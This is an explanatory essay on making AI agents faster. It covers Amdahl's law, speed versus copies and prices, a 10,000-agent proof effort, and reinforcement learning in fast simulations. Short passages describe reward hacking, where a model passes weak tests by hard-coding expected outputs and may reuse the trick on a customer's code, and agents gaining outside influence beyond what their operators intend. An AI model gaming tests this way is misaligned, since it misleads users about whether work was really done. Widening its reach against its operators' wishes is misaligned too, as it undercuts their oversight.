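That would bring the run down to 10.0 hours, which is how long it took with Flash. But the agreement is partly luck, because two errors cancelled out. The models' share of the time fell from about 6.9 hours to 3.8, rather than the 2.8 that the law predicts, partly because a third model did the planning at the same speed in both runs. The time spent on everything else should have stayed the same, but it fell from 7.1 hours to 6.2. Flash is a different model from Pro, so it probably produced different text and different amounts of work for the other software.

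Changing the hardware avoids most of this problem because the model stays the same. The Ultrafast comparison on office tasks is therefore valuable, even though it comes from the supplier.

### Shrinking the part that doesn't speed up

Time outside the model can sometimes be reduced. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to do this before its customers could benefit from fast chips. When Codex fixes a bug, it sends dozens of requests to the model, with a tool call after most of them. For each request, OpenAI's servers checked and processed the whole conversation again. Customers barely noticed the delay while models wrote about 65 tokens a second, but once GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark could write nearly 1,000, they had to wait for the servers before they could use the model.

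The engineers kept a connection open between requests so that the servers could keep the conversation in memory and process only new input. Early customers reported that their agents worked up to 40% faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports an 80% reduction in overhead per round trip.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that the overhead was half a second per request and that each request produced 500 tokens:

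| | 65 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Total with 0.5 s overhead | 8.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Total with 0.1 s overhead | 7.8 s | 0.6 s |

Cutting the overhead saves 5% of the agent's total time with the slow model and 40% with the fast one. A model 15 times as fast makes the agent 8 times as fast with the old overhead, but with the lower overhead the agent becomes nearly 14 times as fast as it was originally. An improvement that was hardly worth making with the slow model is therefore one of the best available with the fast one.

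An operator can also save time by keeping a computer system ready for the next coding task, which would remove much of the start-up time reported in *AgentCgroup*. Chang and colleagues cut the total time spent searching the web by 19% by storing the results of searches that different users repeated. They also found that programs compiled and ran faster when an agent's system had more processor cores.

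### Which side waits

When an agent works in a simulated world that pauses for its decisions, either the agent or the world can hold up the other. An agent that writes 500 tokens per decision at 750 tokens a second makes 1.5 decisions a second. Suppose that each decision controls a robot for one simulated second, and that the world runs at 14 times real time while it is moving. It then needs 0.07 seconds to carry out a decision, and waits 0.67 seconds for the next one. In general:

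simulated seconds per wall-clock second = d ÷ (n ÷ v + d ÷ r)

Here, d is the simulated time covered by one decision, n the tokens per decision, v the tokens per second and r the world's real-time factor. In the example, the agent and its world together advance at 1.36 times real time, and the world is idle 90% of the time. An infinitely fast world would raise the combined speed only to 1.5 times real time, while doubling the model's speed would raise it to 2.5. The operator could also use the idle time by letting about ten agents take turns on the same simulator, but no agent would finish its own simulated year any sooner.

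Small game-playing networks have the opposite problem, because they need very little computation to choose an action. In the surgical simulator that Ou and colleagues built, simulating one step for 512 soft objects took about 58 milliseconds. If a small network needed one millisecond to choose the next action for all 512 robots, it would be idle 98% of the time. A faster simulator could then shorten each step far more than a faster chip for the network, which would save at most one millisecond.

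If an agent can think while its tools are running, the total time is less than the sum of thinking time and tool time, but never less than the longer of the two. For example, 60 seconds of thinking and 40 seconds of tool use take 100 seconds in sequence and 60 if they overlap completely. *SPORK* proposes that the system guess the model's next tool call and send it while the model is still reasoning. This method saves the most time when thinking and tool use take similar amounts of time. If the thinking in the example becomes ten times faster, the total is 46 seconds in sequence, and complete overlap would only reduce it to 40.

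Running several tools at once also helps, but most tool calls have to wait for the result of the previous one. *SPORK* reports that only 15% to 25% of calls in two common benchmarks could run alongside the previous call.

### Ten days of thinking, four in the laboratory

Scientific research often alternates between thinking and experiments. Suppose that one cycle consists of ten days of reading, analysis and planning, followed by a laboratory test that takes four. If an AI system does all of the thinking, a faster system shortens the 14-day cycle as follows:

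| Speed of thinking | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 14 days | 1 |
| 10× | 5 days | 2.8 |
| 100× | 4.1 days | 3.4 |
| 1,000× | 4.01 days | 3.49 |
| no limit | 4 days | 3.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Once thinking is fast, money is better spent on laboratory equipment than on chips. Going from 100 times to 1,000 times the thinking speed saves about two hours per cycle. If the laboratory instead finished its test in two days, the cycle would take 2.1 days at 100 times the thinking speed, for an overall speed-up of 6.7.

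AI research has the same structure, with computer experiments in place of laboratory work. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a machine-learning research agent spent 90% of its time waiting for its experiments to run. A model that thought instantly would have sped up the whole task by a factor of only 1.1, although faster computers could also shorten the experiments.

### Spigler's reply

Spigler's cycle of fast work inside the simulation and experiments outside gets around part of this limit, because the agents can use their extra thinking time to make better use of each experiment. Spigler suggested that they plan the outside work in advance and give efficient instructions to a large number of people or machines at once. The time for a whole project is:

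project time = number of rounds × (thinking per round ÷ s + outside work per round)

At ordinary speed, a project with five of the 14-day cycles above takes 70 days. Thinking 100 times faster reduces this to 20.5 days. If the agents also think ten times as much before each round, and this lets them design tests that answer the same questions in two rounds, each round takes one day of thinking and four in the laboratory. The project then takes ten days, a speed-up of 7, which is twice the limit in the table. Without fast thinking, the two-round plan would take 208 days, much longer than the original 70, because each round would need 100 days of thinking.

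Batches only work when the agents can specify the tests in advance. If the goal is to find the best of twenty candidate materials, a laboratory with enough equipment can test all twenty in the time it takes to test one. If each result determines what to try next, the batch has to include the follow-up tests for every possible result, so the number of tests grows quickly with each step. With three possible outcomes per test, covering five successive steps in one batch could take 121 tests instead of five. Spigler also notes that sending instructions to many people outside is a safety problem, because it gives the agents more influence over a world their operators may be trying to keep them away from.

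Theoretical work in fields such as mathematics and computer science may need far less outside contact, and Spigler points out that research already includes a good deal of theory and simulation. If a mathematical project needs one day of outside contact in every hundred, the limit on its speed-up is 100 instead of 3.5. That day may be hard to avoid, since people will want to review the results before relying on them. Even the factor of 3.4 from the laboratory example would shorten a ten-year research programme to about three years.

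### Replacing the physical test

Another way around the limit is to run the test itself in simulation. Genesis AI has done this with trials of its robot-control models, which take 200 hours on real robots and under half an hour in simulation.

To check whether simulated results could replace real ones, the company tested three models on 14 tasks, both on real robots and in simulation, with 200 attempts per task. It had trained the models only on real-world data, so they could not have learned to exploit quirks of the simulator. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.93. The models also ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as on real robots. That is probably accurate enough for deciding which of several versions to develop further, but choosing between two versions with almost equal scores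 may still require tests on a real robot.

These figures are Genesis AI's own, for its own robots and tasks. Simulation has replaced only one stage of the company's work. It still collects its training data in the real world, and it needed real trials to check whether the simulated ones were reliable. Carmakers also use simulation alongside physical tests. According to Genesis AI, Waymo drives around 20 million simulated miles a day, and GM still tests on public roads after its simulations.

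Amdahl's law applies to faster tests as well as faster thinking. If a new robot model takes a week (168 hours) to train and 200 hours to test, the total is 368 hours. Replacing the test with a half-hour simulation makes that stage 400 times faster but reduces the total only to 168.5 hours, a speed-up of about 2.2. To go much faster, the company would then have to shorten the training.

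## Dividing compute between speed, copies and larger models

An operator with a fixed number of chips can use them to run one agent faster, run more agents at once, or run a larger model. Spigler estimated that an agent of human ability needs about 10¹⁶ operations a second to think at human speed. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could then run 100 agents in real time, or ten agents at ten times that speed.

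### The assumption behind the estimate

Written as a formula, the estimate is:

operations per second = 10¹⁶ × number of agents × speed-up

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about a thousand of them have a peak output of 10¹⁸. The figure of 10¹⁶ for one agent is a middle value. Spigler collected estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵, though the highest are for detailed copies of a brain, which are unlikely to be the most efficient way to build an AI. At 10¹³ per agent, the same thousand chips would run 100,000 agents instead of 100.

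The formula assumes that the compute needed rises in proportion to speed, and that the simulated world takes almost no compute to run. If so, an operator would have little reason to run copies, since one fast agent can do whatever a comparable group can. Copies are worth running mainly if they need less compute than an equivalent increase in speed.

Spigler considered whether compute might have better uses than acceleration but thought this unlikely, partly because agents already train faster than real time. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because robot training has mostly used compute to run more copies rather than to speed up each one. In the robot simulators that Zhang and colleagues compared, the enormous total speeds came from running thousands of worlds in parallel, each slower than real time.

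### What a faster agent costs

The prices of fast language model services offer a more direct test. These services charge per token, so a model that writes 2.5 times as fast costs 2.5 times as much per hour even if the price per token stays the same. This is the increase expected under Spigler's assumption, and any rise in the price per token would push the hourly cost above it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recorded the launch price of fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Output tokens cost $150 per million instead of $25, six times the normal price, for 2.5 times the speed. An hour of the fast agent therefore cost as much as 15 hours of the standard one. For the same money, a customer could run 15 standard agents for an hour, and together they would write six times as much text as the fast one.

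Prices have since fallen. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a post on the site FindSkill, quotes Anthropic as saying that fast mode became three times cheaper with that model, which brought it down to twice the standard price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same terms for the company's newest model, with up to 2.5 times the speed for $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra at six times the standard price, and Harris gave its speed as up to eight times the standard.

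| Service | Speed | Price per token | Cost per hour of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spigler's assumption | s× | 1× | s× |
| Kimi K2 turbo, planned price from September 2025 | 4× | 4× | 16× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 15× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 fast mode | up to 2.5× | 2× | up to 5× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8× | 6× | up to 48× |

Customers paying six times the standard price got 2.5 times the speed in February and up to eight times the speed by the autumn. OpenAI is also selling Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027, when the price will rise to six times the standard. A short-term discount like this is better evidence of what OpenAI wants customers to try than of what the chips cost.

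Customers can also save money by accepting slower service. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off for those that may take up to eight. At 40% off, the same budget buys two thirds more tokens.

### Why speed costs extra

Up to a point, speed is cheap. Erdil's simple formula for a model with 70 billion parameters gives the time per token on different numbers of H100s. Multiplying that time by the number of chips gives the chip time that each token uses. If about 300 users share the machine in every case, the results are:

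| Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per token, relative to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 236 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 14.8 |

Going from one chip to eight makes each user's text appear 6.5 times as fast and adds only 22% to the cost per token, so Spigler's assumption nearly holds. Increasing speed by another 50% more than doubles the cost, and adding chips beyond 26 makes the service slower and more expensive. Erdil shows that in this simple case the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. At top speed on a large machine, the chips spend about two thirds of their time waiting for messages from one another.

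The calculation leaves out the time needed to send 300 users' data between the chips, which is one reason real services put fewer users on a fast machine. With a smaller batch, the chips also have fewer stored notes to read and, in a mixture-of-experts model, fewer experts. If a company cuts the batch from 300 users to 30 and each user then gets text 2.5 times as fast, the machine produces a quarter as many tokens per second, so each token costs four times as much.

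SemiAnalysis calls batch size the main way to trade total output for speed on given hardware. Newer hardware loses a smaller share of its output as speed rises. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Nvidia's GB300 system produced 20 times as many tokens as H100s when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as many at 120 tokens a second. Tripling the speed therefore reduced output by a factor one-fifth as large on the newer system.

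Fast-mode prices may overstate the compute that speed requires, however. SemiAnalysis believed in May 2026 that Opus 4.6's fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product, and found that its speed had fallen from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, only 1.75 times the standard speed. The drop in fast-mode pricing from six times the standard price to twice, at the same advertised speed, also suggests that compute never accounted for the whole premium. Today's prices are a reasonable guide for someone buying a service, but an operator who owns the chips should measure total output at each speed instead.

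### Speed or a better model

OpenAI's price list also lets customers compare the price of speed with the price of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. The less capable GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 at standard speed, so four Sol tokens cost as much as one Astra token. Sol's Ultrafast service costs $30, which is less than Astra at standard speed, but it will cost more than Astra from March 2027, when its price rises to $60.

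SemiAnalysis' own engineers had to choose between speed and a newer model when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, and many of them refused to give up the older, faster model. SemiAnalysis concludes that once a model is smart enough, developers prefer more speed to more intelligence. This is one company's experience with work where a person waits for each reply, so it is weak evidence about agents that work overnight, when nobody notices the wait but a mistake can waste hours.

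Extra speed doesn't help with a problem that the smaller model can't solve. Even on problems it can handle, extra computation may not close the gap, as with the small chess network described earlier. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of a model doesn't make any of them more intelligent. They add that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

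Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a system that can handle 60 choices in a day could handle only 73 if the operator ran 10,000 copies or ran one copy 10,000 times faster. A model that can rule out hopeless combinations without trying them could do far better.

### Work that has to happen in order

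For a given model, the choice between speed and copies depends on how much of the work can be divided. If the copies don't duplicate each other's work, then:

time = (tokens in the part that can't be divided + tokens in the part that can ÷ number of copies) ÷ tokens per second

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from a faster chip, also limits the gain from adding copies. Ten copies at standard speed finish at the same time as one agent at 2.5 times that speed if a third of the work has to happen in order. If the share is larger, the fast agent finishes first, and above 40% it finishes before any number of copies.

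At one extreme, a hundred agents can follow a trail of web pages no faster than one agent can, because the address of each page appears only on the page before it. At the other extreme, a hundred agents can check a hundred unrelated pages for errors in the time one agent takes to check a single page.

In practice, copies working together use more tokens in total than one agent would, because each copy has to read the same background material and tell the others what it has found. Without this overhead, copies that divided the work perfectly would write no more tokens in total than one agent. Genewein and colleagues point to recent studies of how teams of agents trade time against total tokens. The trade-off depends on how much of the task can run in parallel and how the team is organised.

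### One long attempt or many short ones

Copies can also work on the same problem independently, in the hope that one succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. The same number of tokens could instead go to one attempt ten times as long. The better choice depends on why the short attempts fail. If a solution takes 40,000 tokens to work out, ten attempts of 4,000 tokens will probably all stop before they reach it. But if a correct solution fits in 4,000 tokens and most attempts fail because they start in the wrong direction, ten fresh attempts are likely to do better than continuing one that started badly.

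Longer reasoning can also hurt performance. Two models mentioned earlier did best on competition problems with about 12,000 tokens. For such a model, a budget of 48,000 tokens is better used on four attempts than on one long one, provided that someone can tell which answer is right.

That condition matters a lot, as it did for repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. The formula also overestimates the benefit of running copies of one model, because their attempts aren't independent. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, running a thousand copies won't correct the error. For this reason, Spigler proposed making the simulated agents differ from one another, so that they would find different ways to solve a problem.

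### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The largest published example of copies working on one problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

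According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. If they all worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is an upper estimate because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. This averages 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents over 88 hours, close to the standard speed of commercial models. The average is rough, since it includes time spent waiting for tools and may include agents from other groups, but it suggests that the agents did not run unusually fast. A single agent would need five and a half years to write as much at 750 tokens a second, and would have to write about 410,000 tokens a second to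 finish within 88 hours.

At 41 tokens a second, one agent writes 13 million tokens in 88 hours. A line of reasoning passed from agent to agent would have grown no faster, so probably no chain in the run was much longer than that. As far as these averages show, the proof therefore needed no chain of thought longer than about a ten-thousandth of the total work.

OpenAI describes how the agents shared the work:

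1. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, read a stored copy of the internet and run code.
2. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
3. A separate team of nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
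4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group received such ideas.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, which works out to about one per agent every 20 minutes. They wrote 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so most of their writing was not addressed to anyone. Part of the work also had to happen in order, since the solution to the easier problem came first. A faster model could have shortened that stage, but more copies might not have.

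The case doesn't show how much the copies contributed. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the run. It has not reported how 100 or 1,000 agents, or 10,000 copies of an older model, would have done on the same problem. The team of 100 solved a hard problem with about seven agent-months of work, which suggests that the quality of the model mattered a lot. The staff also began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which gave them a useful clue. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the dispute that followed.

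Axios also reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Willison made the same calculation for all the problems OpenAI attempted, which took 300 billion tokens, and got $15 million. At Ultrafast prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would have cost $39 million. For a problem that 10,000 agents could work on in parallel, running more copies was a much cheaper way to finish within a week than running faster ones.

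### Does a larger society think better?

Hutter considered a virtual society that uses all its extra compute to add members. Individuals don't think any faster, and because each has limited compute, their intelligence stays limited even if the algorithms improve. The society as a whole may still produce more inventions per year, but Hutter was less sure that it would become more intelligent. Ant colonies and beehives seem cleverer than single insects, but it isn't obvious that groups keep getting cleverer as they grow, and Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

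A small calculation supports this doubt. If 11 agents judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any single agent. In mathematical research, one correct proof is enough, even if the other 9,999 agents are wrong. Hutter's doubt therefore applies more to a society that has to choose a policy or a research plan than to one searching for proofs.

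Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about groups. They say an AI system can be given more thought through depth (faster sequential computation) or breadth (more parallel computation). They consider either a major advantage over biological brains, even if the returns diminish. They also expect AI groups to coordinate better than human ones. A human company needs layers of managers because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

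But they think human organisations owe their intelligence to diversity as well as numbers, since specialists can do together what people with identical training cannot. They consider it an open question whether copies of one language model can get the same benefit. They observe that today's groups of agents gain efficiency mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial, such as giving the same model different prompts. OpenAI's groups fit this description fairly well, though their different starting problems and exchange of ideas evidently did no harm.

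### Choosing for a particular job

Suppose a company wants agents to rewrite a large program in another programming language. One agent first has to design the new version, which takes 2 million tokens. The program has 200 parts, each of which takes 300,000 tokens to rewrite, and no part depends on the others. Finally, one agent has to join the parts and fix the bugs that appear, which takes 4 million tokens.

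The company can begin by working out which steps have to wait for others. At 50 tokens a second, the design takes 11.1 hours, each part 1.7 hours and the final stage 22.2 hours. These stages must run in order, so at this speed the job takes at least 35 hours, however many agents the company uses. The options below use a standard price of $40 per million tokens and a fast mode at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price. They exclude input tokens and time spent running tools.

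| Plan | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at standard speed | 15.3 days | $2,640 |
| 200 agents at standard speed | 35 hours | $2,640 |
| 200 agents, all in fast mode | 14 hours | $5,280 |
| 200 agents, fast mode for the design and final stage only | 15 hours | $2,880 |

The best plan depends on the deadline. If the company has two days, 200 agents at standard speed are enough. If it needs the program tomorrow, it should pay for speed only on the steps that hold up other work, which saves 20 hours for $240. Running the 200 parts in fast mode as well would save one more hour for another $2,400. If there is no hurry, a discounted background service might do for parts that need only one request each. It is much less suitable for an agent that sends dozens of requests in a row, because each request might wait for hours.

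The company also has to decide how many attempts to make at each part. If automatic tests can show within seconds whether a part works, making three attempts at each part adds $4,800, and the company can keep whichever version passes. That may be worthwhile for parts that often fail. But if an engineer has to spend an hour reading each version, 600 versions take 600 hours to read, and the agents' speed hardly matters. The money would then be better spent on one careful attempt by a more capable model, even at several times the price per token.

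## Training in fast simulations and moving the skill to the real world

Spigler's best evidence for accelerated agents was that reinforcement learning already trained agents in simulations that ran faster than real time. Such agents have since beaten professional players at complicated video games and made physical legged robots walk, after practice that would have taken months or centuries at normal speed. Whether these results support Spigler's proposal depends on what the simulations speed up.

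### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground and climb stairs. They trained 4,096 simulated copies on a single graphics card, with one neural network controlling them all. The training repeated these steps:

1. The network receives a description of each robot's situation, including its speed, its joint positions and the height of the ground at 108 points around it. It then chooses a target position for every joint.
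2. The simulator moves all the robots forward by a fiftieth of a second.
3. The program gives each robot a reward. A robot earns points for walking at the requested speed and in the requested direction, and loses points for collisions, jerky movements and strain on its motors.
4. After 24 rounds of steps 1 to 3, the program has 98,304 examples of a situation, an action and a reward. It compares each outcome with the prediction of a second network, the critic, which estimates how many points a robot will earn from a given situation onwards.
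5. The program adjusts the first network so that actions that turned out better than predicted become more likely, and those that turned out worse become less likely. It also corrects the critic, then discards the examples and returns to step 1.

In its simplest form, the comparison in step 4 is:

advantage of an action = reward + 0.99 × prediction after the action − prediction before it

The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic predicted 10 points, and the robot then earned 0.2 and reached a position worth 9.5. The advantage is about −0.4, so the action was a little worse than expected. Rudin and colleagues combined such comparisons over several steps. They used a learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the network's choices.

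They made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes. Since each update used 24 decisions per robot, each robot lived through:

1,500 × 24 × 0.02 seconds = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes

Together, the 4,096 robots gained 34 days of experience. Their combined speed was about 2,500 times real time, but each robot ran at only 0.6 times real time. At 0.6 times real time, a robot learning alone would have needed almost two months to gain the same experience.

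The network sent each description through its layers once to produce an action, both in training and on the real robot, so none of this gave it more time to compute each one. The simulation supplied more examples of what happens after an action, and the program used them to improve the network's immediate response.

Adding robots also stops helping at some point. Rudin and colleagues kept the number of examples per update fixed, so more robots meant a shorter stretch of experience from each. With 16,384 robots and 98,304 examples, each robot takes only six steps between updates, or 0.12 seconds, which shows very little of an action's consequences. Performance dropped sharply when the stretches became too short. It was also slightly worse with very few robots, because successive examples from one robot are much alike. Using 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best compromise between training time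 and skill.

The robots started on easy terrain. A robot that walked off the edge of its square moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one. The height of the stair steps increased with difficulty, from 5 to 20 centimetres. Earlier projects had taken 82 to 120 hours to train robots to sense and cross difficult terrain.

### Centuries of practice at video games

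*A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports running a single Atari game at about 7,200 frames a second on one computer, or 120 times real time. Adding a learning agent slowed this to about 130 actions a second. The agent acted once every five frames, so the game ran at about 11 times real time.

Most later gains came from running many games at once. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) used 360 copies of an agent to collect a billion frames in five to six hours, and the collection rate grew in proportion to the number of copies. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cut a training run from roughly 10 hours to around 20 minutes by spreading it over up to 64 machines, and the agents played as well as before.

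*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared the best-known Atari agents. DQN, from 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game in 9.5 days, while MuZero, from 2019, trained on 20 billion in 12 hours. At 60 frames a second, that is 38.6 days of play for DQN and more than ten years for MuZero.

OpenAI used far more experience for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agent, OpenAI Five, trained on several groups of machines. Ordinary processors ran the games, one pool of GPUs computed the players' actions, and another pool, with up to 1,536 GPUs, updated the network. The agent played 80% of its games against its newest version and the rest against older ones.

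Each game ran at about half real time because the engineers had found that this let them fit slightly more than twice as many games on the machines, which increased the total amount of play. At that speed, one uninterrupted series of games would have covered 90 days of play during the 180 days of training. All the games together covered about 45,000 years, or 250 years a day, according to OpenAI (2019).

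In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none in a version of Dota limited to 17 of its 117 characters. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five. It won 99.0% of the rest.

The game also changed during the long training run. When the engineers switched to a new version of Dota eight days before the championship match, they adapted the trained network and continued training it. Berner and colleagues made more than twenty such transfers, about one every two weeks, because restarting each time would have cost too much.

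DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes agents that play *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army. Each agent gained up to 200 years of experience in 14 days by playing many thousands of games in parallel. AlphaStar beat a top professional 5–0, though the same player later beat a version that had trained for seven days and had to move its view around the map as human players do.

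A later version had similar limits on its view and on how quickly it could act. After 44 days of training, it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The Register (2019) estimated that renting the chips would have cost about $3.2 million.

| Agent | Simulated experience | Wall-clock time | Aggregate speed |
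|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 38.6 days | 9.5 days | 4 |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 10.6 years | 12 hours | 7,700 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | up to 200 years | 14 days | up to 5,200 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 180 days | 91,000 |
| ANYmal, rough ground | 34 days | 20 minutes | 2,500 |

The amount of experience an agent needs is a poor measure of how hard a task is, because better learning methods also reduce it. Dorner estimates that the number of frames needed to match DQN's score halved about every 11 months.

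### Practising on software

The same kind of loop can train a language model to repair programs. The model works on a faulty program and receives a reward of 1 if the program's tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

One method for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. It compares the attempts with one another, so it doesn't need a critic:

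advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. The program then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

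Robots have the same difficulty when rewards are rare. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, tested several methods, including PPO and a version of GRPO, on 50 robot-arm tasks and 20 kinds of obstacle course. Simulating everything on one GPU reduced training from days or weeks to hours. But on the obstacle courses, training on many tasks at once didn't help the robots find rare rewards. They had to start on easy courses and move to harder ones after completing at least 80% of a course. A language model could similarly start with faults it already repairs some of the time.

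A language model may write thousands of tokens before it acts, whereas the walking network chooses an action almost at once. Training can improve how the model uses those tokens, so training a language model is a closer parallel to Spigler's proposal than training a walking robot.

Simulated software environments can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the tests try only three inputs, a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected answers will pass. Training then reinforces this trick as much as a real repair, and the model may use it again on a customer's program.

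### Worlds that a neural network generates

A neural network can learn the rules of a simulated world from recordings, such as video of a game together with the player's actions, so programmers don't have to write them. During training, the network predicts the next picture from the earlier pictures and the latest action, and the training program adjusts the network by comparing its prediction with the real picture. Afterwards, the network can generate a world by itself. An agent chooses an action, the network produces the next picture, and that picture becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

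If the network generates 50 pictures a second and each simulated second needs 25, the world runs at twice real time. Each picture depends on the one before, so running more worlds at once is again easier than speeding up a single one.

Mistakes can build up because the network generates each new picture from its own earlier output. If each picture has a 99.9% chance of containing no serious error, a sequence of 1,000 pictures has only a 37% chance of containing none. At 25 pictures per simulated second, that sequence lasts 40 simulated seconds.

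A learned simulation can also omit images. MuZero learned to predict only what it needed to choose a move: the reward, the most promising next moves and how well the game was likely to go. It collected experience from the actual Atari games, then used its learned model to look ahead before each move. Dorner gives its median score as 731% after 200 million frames, the same amount of experience as DQN had, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. MuZero uses more computation for each action because it first tries out several continuations in its model.

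An agent that practises only in a learned world can do well by exploiting the network's errors. For example, a network trained on videos of Breakout might sometimes show the ball bouncing back even though the paddle missed it. The agent might then learn to leave the paddle still, and would lose as soon as it played the actual game. Engineers can correct the errors the agent has found by occasionally letting it play the actual game, adding the recordings to the network's training data, and resuming training. But the speed of training then depends partly on how fast the actual game runs. The delay is small for an Atari game running at 120 times real time, but much larger for a robot practising in a kitchen.

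### The reality gap

Agents that play video games compete in the same program they trained in, so only their opponents are new, but new opponents can still cause problems. The Register notes that AlphaStar was not very robust against tactics it had not seen before, and 29 teams found ways to beat OpenAI Five in public games.

A robot trained in simulation has to work in the real world, which behaves differently. This difference is called the reality gap, and a robot can fall because of an error in friction, a slow motor or a misleading camera picture. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, so it can also produce skills that depend on the simulator's errors. For instance, agents that learned to drive simplified simulated cars succeeded in fewer than half their drives once the cars had realistic weight and grip.

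Engineers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real machine. The ANYmal robot's motors contain springs and are hard to describe with equations, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the force each motor would produce. They also based the simulated sensors' errors on measurements from the robot.

Genesis AI runs a simulated robot and a real one side by side from the same starting position to find where they begin to differ. Engineers can feed the controlling network pictures from the real camera, pictures from the simulator, or a mixture. If the robots behave alike until the simulated pictures replace the real ones, the problem is in the pictures. By swapping other parts one at a time, engineers can separate errors in the physics from delays in the robot's electronics, which they couldn't do from a failed task alone.

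Some properties vary too much for one measurement to be enough, because floors may be dusty or wet and a robot's parts wear out. Engineers therefore vary the simulation at random, a method called domain randomization. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different friction coefficient, from 0.5 to 1.25, and pushed it every ten seconds. A network that has to keep the robot upright under all these conditions can't rely on one exact value. But engineers can vary only what they have thought of, and a network trained to handle many kinds of floor may make the robot walk less efficiently on the actual one.

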